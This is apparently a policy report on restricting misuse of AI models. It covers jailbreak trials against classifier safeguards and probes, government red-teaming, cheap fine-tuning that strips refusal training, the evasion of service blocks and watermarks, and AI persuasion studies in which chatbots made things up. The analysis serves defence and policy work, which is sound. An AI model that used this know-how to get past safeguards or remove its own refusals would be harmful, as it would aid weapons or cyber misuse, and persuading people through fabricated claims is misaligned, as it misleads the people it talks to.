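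In another experiment directly relevant to foreign models, Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of prompts from their bounty programme on versions of Claude with different layers of protection. With no safeguards, about 16% of the prompts got an answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded reply. The share was low probably because participants had reworded the questions to get them past the filter. Refusal training reduced the share only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Nearly all of the protection against these prompts therefore came from the filters rather than from the refusal training, which stays in a downloaded copy of a model.

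### The system of January 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by attacking Anthropic's older design, which used one classifier to judge the prompt and another to judge the answer. Some harmful exchanges got past both because neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own. Jailbreaks that exploited this flaw also made the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32% and another cut it to 49%, so an attacker who got through would have received worse advice. The researchers were not much reassured, because the gap between the two scores suggested that someone could find a jailbreak that reduced the model's performance less.

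Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is writing. It took 50% more computation to run than the older pair. To reduce this, they arranged the classifiers in a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier never refuses anything itself, so it can be oversensitive. About 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier.

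Activation probes reduced computation the most. When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The formula is *p* = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*), where *p* is the probability, *a* the activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A probe adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For a mid-sized Google model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

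A simple probe raises too many false alarms because one odd token can produce a high score. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens during training and give most weight to the positions where the harm scores are highest. This lets the probe give a harmless opening a low score even when the answer later becomes dangerous.

In the finished system, a probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to an exchange classifier. The final score weights the two outputs nearly equally. The combination performs better than either one alone, apparently because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. However, only the party running the model can use a probe, so a government gateway in front of a foreign service could not.

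Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with paid attackers. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if, on more than five of eight weapons questions, it drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
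| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Finished system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the finished system. The single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1% of what the guarded model uses, compared with 23.7% a year earlier.

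The reduction in compute is the best supported of these results. Refusals fell by less than it appears. Anthropic describes the rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from 0.38% in 2025, but in the 2026 trials the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate designs refused fewer than the finished system.

The counts are too small to rank the designs by robustness with much confidence. If the finished system were no better than the older design, there would be about a 12% chance that attackers found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about 50% if it were as good as the cascade. The trials also used different questions, payments and underlying models, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

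Cunningham and colleagues also mention in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, although nobody in the programme had. A clean record in a bounty programme therefore depends a good deal on who takes part, and a foreign intelligence service would probably resemble the outside experts more than the participants.

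### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

The 4.4% figure from 2025 came from a list of attacks that existed before the test began. Developers like such lists because they take few resources to run and give results that can be compared across versions. However, they tend to overstate robustness because the attacks do not change when they fail. Developers can also train a filter on the attacks they expect in the test. Sharma and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside 5,681 attempts built from methods that the training had not covered. That is better practice, but these attempts were still fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker would revise an attack that failed.

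Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025; USENIX Security 2026) by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers introducing most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark for AI agents, Jain, Hartmann and Li had one language model attack another in 21 scenarios. When they scored only the attacker's opening move, it succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time. When they allowed 15 rounds, in which the attacker could see earlier replies and change course, it succeeded in 8.3% to 19.0% of cases. Repetition alone would produce some of that rise, since 15 independent tries at 1% each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. The defending models also had no memory of earlier attempts,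 whereas the operator of a real service can keep track of them.

A model's failure rate in a single scenario can also be far above its average. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had fairly similar overall failure rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attackers beat the Claude model 60% of the time and the OpenAI model 7% of the time. An adaptive attacker will look for such a scenario and keep using it.

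Fixed lists are still useful for exposing weak products. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models, tested against combinations of more than 60 publicly documented attack methods. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right. Failing such a test is strong evidence that a safeguard is weak, but passing mainly shows that the developer has dealt with publicly known attacks.

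The comparison also shows a limit on how far any one company's filter can protect a country. An attacker refused by one model can put the same question to another. Two of these four American models were easy to break, so the strong filters on the other two protected the public only against people who did not try other models.

### What government testers find

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacks commercial models in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the safeguards on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a flaw that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would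 need far longer.

Those figures describe only two systems and do not establish a general trend. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and basic, widely available methods still broke some recent models. Protection was usually much weaker outside biology, even on the same model. Open-weight models were among the quickest to break. More capable models were not noticeably safer. In one comparison of models, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. The institute attributes the strength of a safeguard mostly to the effort a developer puts into it. A government may therefore be able to improve safeguards by setting requirements for its own companies, but this does not help with a foreign developer who does not make the effort.

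The tests of 2026 gave similar results. In February, UK AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In the spring, its experts found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. Finding it took six hours of expert work, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem then kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's fix.

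Six or seven hours is less than a day's work for one specialist. A state could easily afford that, though a lone amateur might never succeed. The testers also have an advantage over criminals, since a developer who has invited them in presumably does not close their accounts halfway through. They tell the companies what they find, whereas a criminal with a working jailbreak would keep it secret. In The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, says the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us".

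### Three flags and a closed account

Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.5% success rate for attempts to get a harmful answer with both classifiers running. If each attempt has that chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the attacker has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that stops 199 attempts out of 200 is therefore, on its own, little obstacle to someone who can automate the attempts and run them for a few hours.

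Now suppose the filter flags every failure and the operator closes an account after three flags. One account then gives the attacker three tries and a 1.5% chance of success, because 1 − 0.995³ is about 0.015. A hundred accounts give 300 tries and a 78% chance. The classifier has not improved, but the attacker now needs dozens of accounts for a good chance of success, and each may require a telephone number, a payment card or an identity document. If the operator could link related accounts and limit the attacker to five, the chance of success would fall to about 7%.

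The assumptions favour the defender. A skilled attacker's later attempts are better than the first, and some failures raise no flag because the model gave a useless answer. The rule would also hurt honest customers if the operator applied it mechanically. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sent 5,000 harmless messages would have a 46% chance of collecting three flags. The operator would need to count flags over a limited period or have a person review the account before closing it.

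A universal jailbreak that has worked once will probably work on the next question too, so the harm depends on how long it keeps working. An operator who keeps logs has some chance of finding the conversation, and can then retrain the classifier and protect the whole service at once. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier tests against its new models to check that earlier fixes still work.

OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release in September 2026, with refusal training, classifiers and a separate search for abuse after the fact, according to its *path to astra*. For the previous model, GPT-5.6, it had already added classifiers that read activations. It is also stricter with accounts it considers risky. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, leaving about one in twelve to the other safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

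Account closure, logging and patching therefore provide much of the protection that seems, from the headline figures, to come from classifiers. These measures all require control of the service, so they do not work against someone who runs a model on private hardware.

### Narrow fields and broad ones

Anthropic's classifiers target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These subjects suit a filter because the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few honest people need the most dangerous details. UK AISI likewise says that where a type of misuse has few benign uses, a developer can block it strictly without annoying many customers. Cyber security is harder, since the person asking how to exploit a flaw may be responsible for fixing it. For political persuasion, nobody could write the constitution for a classifier, because a misleading leaflet may contain nothing recognisably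 forbidden.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested chatbots on less favourable subjects. It chose the four most used as of April 2026, including Claude, and asked two of them to help plan a bombing and the other two an attack on the electricity grid. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that all four refused at first, but that each then produced what the investigators considered a viable plan in under 12 hours. A car bomb or a raid on a substation falls outside the weapons categories that Anthropic's published classifiers cover, so the result does not contradict the trials above. But it means a country could not apply the figures for nerve agents to terrorism in general.

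Within those limits, the trials are a good reason to put filters on a country's own most capable models. With about 1% more computing and one refusal in 2,000 exchanges, a developer can turn a ten-minute job into one that takes a specialist most of a day and that most other people fail at. A government can require such filters from companies in its jurisdiction and send testers to check them. But as domestic filters improve, attackers have more reason to use a foreign model instead.

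## Blocking foreign services and downloadable models

A government that requires filters on domestic models may also try to block foreign ones. It has several ways to block a model offered as a hosted service, but very few once people have downloaded the weights.

### How a state blocks a hosted service

An internet provider can interrupt a connection to a chatbot at several points. A user's device first looks up the numerical address of the service, and the provider can return a false answer. If the device already has the right address, the provider can discard traffic to that address. Most browsers also send the site's name before encryption starts, so the provider can watch for that name and cut the connection. Blocking an address can also cut off access to unrelated sites, because large hosting companies place many customers behind one address.

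Users can get around all of these blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and routes it through a server in another country. Their internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN. A state can block VPNs too, and China and Russia block many of them, but businesses use the same technology to connect their offices, so a complete ban would disrupt their work.

Governments can also restrict a chatbot without blocking it on the network. If app stores remove it, new users cannot install it, but existing copies and the website usually keep working. Banning it from official devices protects the government's own data but does not restrict anyone else's use. A data-storage rule requires the operator to keep residents' data inside the country, where courts and police can access it. If the operator refuses, the state has a legal ground to block the service.

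Blocking a foreign service or model affects a student asking about an essay as much as someone asking for help with a poison. It suits a country that distrusts the provider and so wants to keep everyone off the service. It is poorly suited to preventing misuse, because nearly everyone who loses access is harmless, and the few who are not have the strongest reason to look for a way around the block.

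### The restrictions on DeepSeek

The chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, topped app-store charts in January 2025, and several governments restricted it within weeks. Most worried more about where users' data went than about what the model might help people do.

| Government | Measure | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | The data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app left Italian app stores | The service through a VPN; downloaded weights |
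| Taiwan, early 2025 | Ban in government agencies | Private use |
| Australia, February 2025 | Removal from federal government devices | Private use |
| South Korea, February to April 2025 | Suspension of new app downloads | The website and copies already installed |
| United States, from 2025 | Bans on government devices by the Navy, the Commerce Department and several states | Private use |
| United States, 2026 | Homeland Security order to civilian agencies | Private use; military and intelligence systems |

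South Korea lifted its suspension of DeepSeek after about ten weeks, once the company had changed how it handled personal data. The suspension worked as leverage because DeepSeek wanted Korean customers. It would not put the same pressure on a hostile intelligence service, which has no such customers to lose.

The American order of 2026 goes further than the earlier bans. The Secretary of Homeland Security signed it in July, and the department made it public in October. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their networks, along with other companies' tools that use its models, unless they obtain an exception. An agency owns its computers, runs its network and chooses its suppliers, so it can enforce a ban far more easily than a country can. TechRadar's *DHS orders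 federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* notes that the order does not apply to privately owned computers.

Even an agency may struggle to find every tool the order covers, because a product built on an open-weight model may not be recognisable as such. YandexGPT 5 Pro, a Russian model, started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, and the American company Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. An agency that buys such a product mostly has to rely on the seller to say which model it was built on.

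The department's reasons also apply unevenly to the hosted service and to local copies. It objected that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China and could pass it to the authorities. That is a serious objection to the hosted service, but a copy of the weights on an American server sends nothing to China unless the surrounding software does. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports the other stated reason, that the models themselves may contain malware or security flaws. This concern applies to local copies too.

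None of the governments in the table appears to have published figures on how much use its restrictions prevented.

### What users do after a block

In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found a significant rise in the use of tools for getting round censorship over the same period. The disruption was brief, but the recovery does not directly measure evasion, because some programmers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT.

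China blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI also declines to serve the country. To test whether researchers used it despite such restrictions, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused. They estimated that researchers had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of scientific preprints by August 2023, and that the share was higher in countries without legal access, including China and Russia. Greater demand for help with English might explain this, so they also compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still higher in those with restrictions.

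Scientists are better than most people at getting around a block, so the result probably overstates how often the general population does so. But their training would also make their misuse of biology or chemistry the most dangerous. Neither study isolates the effect of a state's network block, because OpenAI was also turning users away in both cases.

The largest measured effect comes from an operator acting alone. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, but many Russians used it anyway until the company tightened its checks in the autumn of 2026. Ведомости's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reports an industry estimate that about nine in ten active Russian accounts then faced some restriction, from a demand for identity documents to a complete block. Fewer than 5% of the users whom Anthropic asked to confirm their identity managed to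 do so. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from a technical manager at MWS AI, a Russian company that sells its own models. A large effect is still plausible, because an operator can see payment details, documents and patterns of use, whereas an internet provider can see little more than an address.

Many of those users seem to have moved to other models. *Claude массово блокирует россиян* (2026) cites figures from another Russian company, where the share of queries going to Chinese models rose from 15.4% in May to 38% in November. These figures cover only one company, and they start months before the worst of the blocks, so the blocks explain only part of the rise. More than half of the MWS AI customers surveyed planned to use more Chinese open-weight models because they feared a Western service could suddenly become unavailable.

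Others paid middlemen. Russia had almost no unofficial sellers of access to foreign models at the end of 2025 and about 50 by August 2026, according to UA.News' *Російський бізнес витрачає мільйони на тіньовий доступ до ChatGPT і Claude*. Together they took in 100–150 million roubles a month (somewhat under $2 million), compared with about 700 million roubles for legal resellers. These figures come from one of the legal resellers. Industry sources told Russian journalists that some Chinese middlemen charge about a tenth of the normal price and make their money by keeping customers' questions and answers. A country that blocks a service to protect its citizens' data could therefore leave some of them worse off.

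Anthropic acted for its own reasons, and the defending country cannot count on an operator having reasons to act. *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. The estimate covers every kind of violation worldwide, not only evasion of regional limits. Even so, a company with full control of its service earned well over a billion dollars from customers it later classified as violators. Russian analysts linked the stricter checks to its approaching stock-market listing.

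### Russia's ban that never came

Russia came close to giving itself broad powers over foreign models. A government draft of March 2026 would have let the state restrict or prohibit a category of "cross-border" AI technologies. According to Holod's *ChatGPT захотели запретить в России* (2026), any AI service with more than 500,000 users a day would also have had to store user information in Russia for three years. The rules would have taken effect in September 2027. Мінфін's *В росії готують заборону на ChatGPT та Gemini* (2026) noted that the makers of ChatGPT and Claude had already closed them to Russians, so Russian businesses that resold access were the most exposed.

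By June the government had dropped the idea. Кодачигов (2026) reported in *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* that businesses could still choose their technology, and that foreign systems already used in sensitive sectors could remain until 2032 if their data stayed in Russia. A much narrower law took effect on 1 September 2026. It mainly supports Russian developers of large models, though it may also apply to foreign developers who serve Russian users.

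*Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) helps explain the retreat. It reports that several leading Russian models are built on Chinese weights and that the state savings bank's GigaChat has a design modelled on DeepSeek's. A sweeping ban on foreign AI could therefore have covered much of what Russia considers domestic AI. An official at a Russian AI company had argued in March that DeepSeek and Qwen were safe to run on local servers because no data would leave the country. Local hosting addresses data leaks, but it doesn't limit what users can ask the model for.

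### Why a released model is out of reach

A government can order a domestic download site to delete an open-weight model, but it cannot find the copies on private drives. The developer cannot see what people do with those copies or correct them when someone finds a weakness. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

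The refusals a developer trained into the model are also easy to remove. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, retrained versions of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 on a single graphics processor. The largest model afterwards refused about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests and kept its general ability. Newer models are larger and cost more to retrain, but removing refusals takes far less work than teaching a model chemistry. Once one skilled person has done it and published the result, everyone else needs only to download it.

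Criminals do use these models. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The number of countries doesn't show how much the model helped, since some of the attackers might have managed without it.

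### Training that resists tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards survive retraining by simulating attacks during training. At each stage, the software copies the model and retrains the copy as an attacker would. It then adjusts the original so that the attacked copy does badly at dangerous tasks, while also penalising any loss of ordinary ability. Repeating this many times should produce weights from which dangerous skill is hard to recover. In their tests, the protection held against many attacks that had quickly undone earlier methods, though the model lost some general ability.

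Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this defence and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that modest changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat the protection. As with fixed lists of jailbreaks, the model had learned to resist particular attacks, and an attacker with a private copy could try others.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training text and then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing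 information if somebody put it into the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

Filtering training data probably suits biology better than computer security. A developer can leave out a few specialised areas of virology without spoiling a general assistant, but the knowledge needed to find a flaw in software is largely the knowledge needed to write and repair software. Filtering also requires the foreign developer's cooperation, because a defending country cannot filter the training data of a model that somebody else has already released. A hostile developer would have no wish to cooperate.

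### How long the delay lasts

If nobody can recall open models, the best remaining hope is that they lag behind hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. In July 2026, UK AISI put the gap at four to seven months for two Chinese models on cyber tasks. Rescorla's estimate for the best Chinese models was longer, at six months to a year.

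If a closed model gained a dangerous new ability in January, an attacker who could not get past its filters might have a comparable open model by May or, for some cyber tasks, by August. This lag gives no protection against abilities open models already have, such as writing a convincing phishing message in good English. Blocking the newest hosted models will therefore hardly affect phishing.

The estimates are averages over tests, and developers can tune a model to do well on tests, so the practical gap may be somewhat wider. Hardware widens the gap further for people without much money. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill a terabyte of memory and need more than a dozen data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. A state can easily buy or rent those, and a well-organised criminal group probably can too. A lone amateur would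 have to rent them from a cloud company, which might ask who he is, or use a smaller and weaker model.

### Filters at domestic hosts

Most people and businesses that use an open-weight model reach it through a cloud company or an application rather than running it themselves, which gives the defending country a place to impose controls. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for customer service but told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. Such a provider can do nearly everything that Anthropic does to protect Claude.

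A host can add classifiers to a foreign model whose developer had not. The protection could be substantial, since Anthropic's classifiers were much more effective than its refusal training. The host can also test whether the model writes insecure code before offering it to customers, although the test might miss a well-hidden backdoor.

A government could require this of every domestic host above a certain size. The rule would reach ordinary users, careless businesses and unskilled wrongdoers who take whatever is easiest, but not people who own their hardware or rent processors abroad. It would only partly reach customers who rent bare processors domestically and install the model themselves, because the cloud company does not see their prompts. The company can check who its customers are and watch for unusual amounts of computing, but neither check reveals what a model is writing.

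Model hubs, the websites that distribute weights, can do less. A hub can decline to carry a model, ask users to identify themselves before downloading it, or take down copies altered to stop refusing requests. This makes such copies harder for casual searchers to find. It works best in the first hours after a release, before other sites have copied the files, and hubs in other countries may follow different rules. Removing a model also makes it harder for defenders to obtain, and Hugging Face, which runs the largest American hub, itself used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to respond to an attack in 2026.

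### American and Chinese plans at the end of 2026

The US government has so far discouraged the use of Chinese open-weight models rather than banning them. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), by mid-October 2026 it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over copying American models. The Entity List restricts what Americans may export to a named company. Listing a developer might slow work on its next model, but would not remove existing copies of models it has already released.

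In November, officials were discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by Hindustan Times, describes the plan as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two House committee chairmen had opened an investigation into companies' use of Chinese AI.

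Disclosure would help customers who want to know where a product comes from, and would make it easier for agencies to follow the DeepSeek order. It would have no effect on criminals, who would not disclose their suppliers. It would also have to overcome strong commercial demand for Chinese models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times notes in *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed* that Chinese models held the top four places by usage over 30 days in the autumn on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily, so the ranking probably overstates Chinese models' share of overall business use.

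China may do more than the United States to restrict access to Chinese weights. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed to add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model's weights would need a licence if the model passed any one of three thresholds:

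- 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, about five times the most that any released Chinese model is thought to have used
- two trillion parameters, which only four Chinese models had reached, Kimi K3 among them
- a place in the world's top ten on some public measure, such as performance, usage or safety

The last threshold is vague enough to cover almost any prominent model, but the draft is less strict than its thresholds suggest. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports of open-source technology could receive automatic licences. Weights that are already public are exempt, which gives laboratories an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. In early December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026),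 still described the amendments as a proposal, but a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies was already in force.

Some companies had changed their practices before any final rule. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons too. If the companies made these reductions by training the models to refuse, users of any open version can probably undo them, whereas leaving out the relevant training data should last longer. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would also ban exports of some deepfake detectors or require licences for them, which would take a defensive tool away from other countries.

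AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposed controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If Beijing refused licences for new weights, foreigners who wanted the best Chinese models would have to use services that Chinese companies run. That would make criminal misuse easier to control, provided those companies chose to filter. It would be worse for a country that distrusts them, because its residents' questions would go to China and companies hosting models there could no longer put filters around the newest ones. An export licence also does not restrict an operator inside China who uses a model against targets abroad.

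## Detecting AI-made content, fraud and dangerous DNA orders

A defender who cannot reach a foreign model can only screen for its outputs at social platforms, mail services, banks and DNA suppliers, as Nouri proposes. Detectors in these places have very different information. A platform has little more than the video file and the account that posted it, whereas a bank knows who its customer is and where the money is going.

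### Faked pictures, voices and text

A detector of synthetic media is a classifier trained on real and generated examples. Generators can leave traces, such as odd regularities in the fine grain of a picture or lip movements that do not quite match the sound. The defender can look for these without help from the model's operator, so a detector could in principle work on the output of a hostile foreign model.

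Detectors do much better in the laboratory than on material from the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) is a test collection of fakes that circulated in 2024, with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Leading open-source detectors did far worse on it than on earlier benchmarks, with AUC falling by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so a detector that started near 1 would end up little better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better than open-source ones, but still worse than human forensic analysts.

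Some of that gap came from poor tuning. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) cites accuracies on the collection of 61% to 69% for three open-source models with extra training, and 82% for the best commercial product. It reports that adjusting the settings of one simple open-source method raised its accuracy by 18 points to 81%. A country could therefore get close to the best commercial product's performance without buying it. But 81% accuracy still means a mistake on nearly one item in five, and generators have improved since 2024.

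Part of the problem is that the images used to train detectors can contain accidental shortcuts, as *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes in its review of tests on real-world material. If the real pictures have been JPEG-compressed and the fakes have not, a detector can score well by recognising compression. It then fails on social media because platforms compress nearly everything. An adversary can also alter a picture to defeat a detector. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark on which simple changes in image quality defeated most open-source detectors, and another, built from images that had deceived people, on which the best ones did little better than chance.

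Detectors of AI-written text have a more mixed record. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 after reporting that it caught only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Newer products are much better. Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, found in 2025 that the best commercial detector made very few errors of either kind on medium and long passages. Short messages are harder to classify because they contain fewer words, and propaganda and fraud often come in short messages.

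Even a perfect text detector would show only whether AI wrote a message, and the platform would still have to find out whether the message is harmful. Companies, students and people writing in a second language use AI for a large amount of harmless text, so a platform that removed everything machine-written would remove mostly harmless material.

### Marks that the operator has to add

In a well-known scheme for watermarking text, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before it picks each new word. It then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words and calculate

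*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)),

where *T* is the number of words, *G* the number of green ones, and *γ* the share of the vocabulary that is green. The result measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-word passage contains 130 green words. Chance alone would give about 100. The passage's *z* score is 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 10,000 would score that high. If somebody rewrites the passage until only 110 green words remain, *z* drops to 1.4. About one unmarked passage in eleven would score at least that high, so the score is too weak to show that the passage was watermarked. Watermarks in pictures and sound work differently, but editing the file can weaken them too.

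For a defending country, a bigger problem than rewriting is that the model's operator must add the watermark. Google watermarks the output of its Gemini models, and the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer generative models in Europe to make their output recognisable as artificial. These measures help against people who misuse mainstream services, but a hostile operator has no reason to add a watermark, and someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the software that adds it.

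A provenance record documents where authentic material came from. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement of when it made the file and what it changed, and the signature no longer matches if someone alters the file afterwards. The main industry standard, C2PA, works this way. The honest publisher controls this process and needs no cooperation from the forger. However, a screenshot doesn't carry the record, and uploading a file to many platforms removes it. Most genuine footage has no record, so a missing one is poor evidence of a fake. A government can sign its own announcements and teach people to check them, but it cannot do this for a bystander's video of a riot.

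### Persuasion that survives an accurate label

Even if a platform correctly labelled every machine-written message, the labels might do little to reduce the messages' effect on readers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint by researchers at Oxford, UK AISI and elsewhere, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

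Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later coaching, in which they practised against the AI, did not significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

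The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made only 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

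AI can persuade people without falsehoods. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a chatbot's claims passed an accuracy check, and false claims were not the main source of its influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI influenced voters mostly with relevant facts and evidence. A fact-checking filter would find little to remove from such conversations, and most democracies would not want it to remove true arguments.

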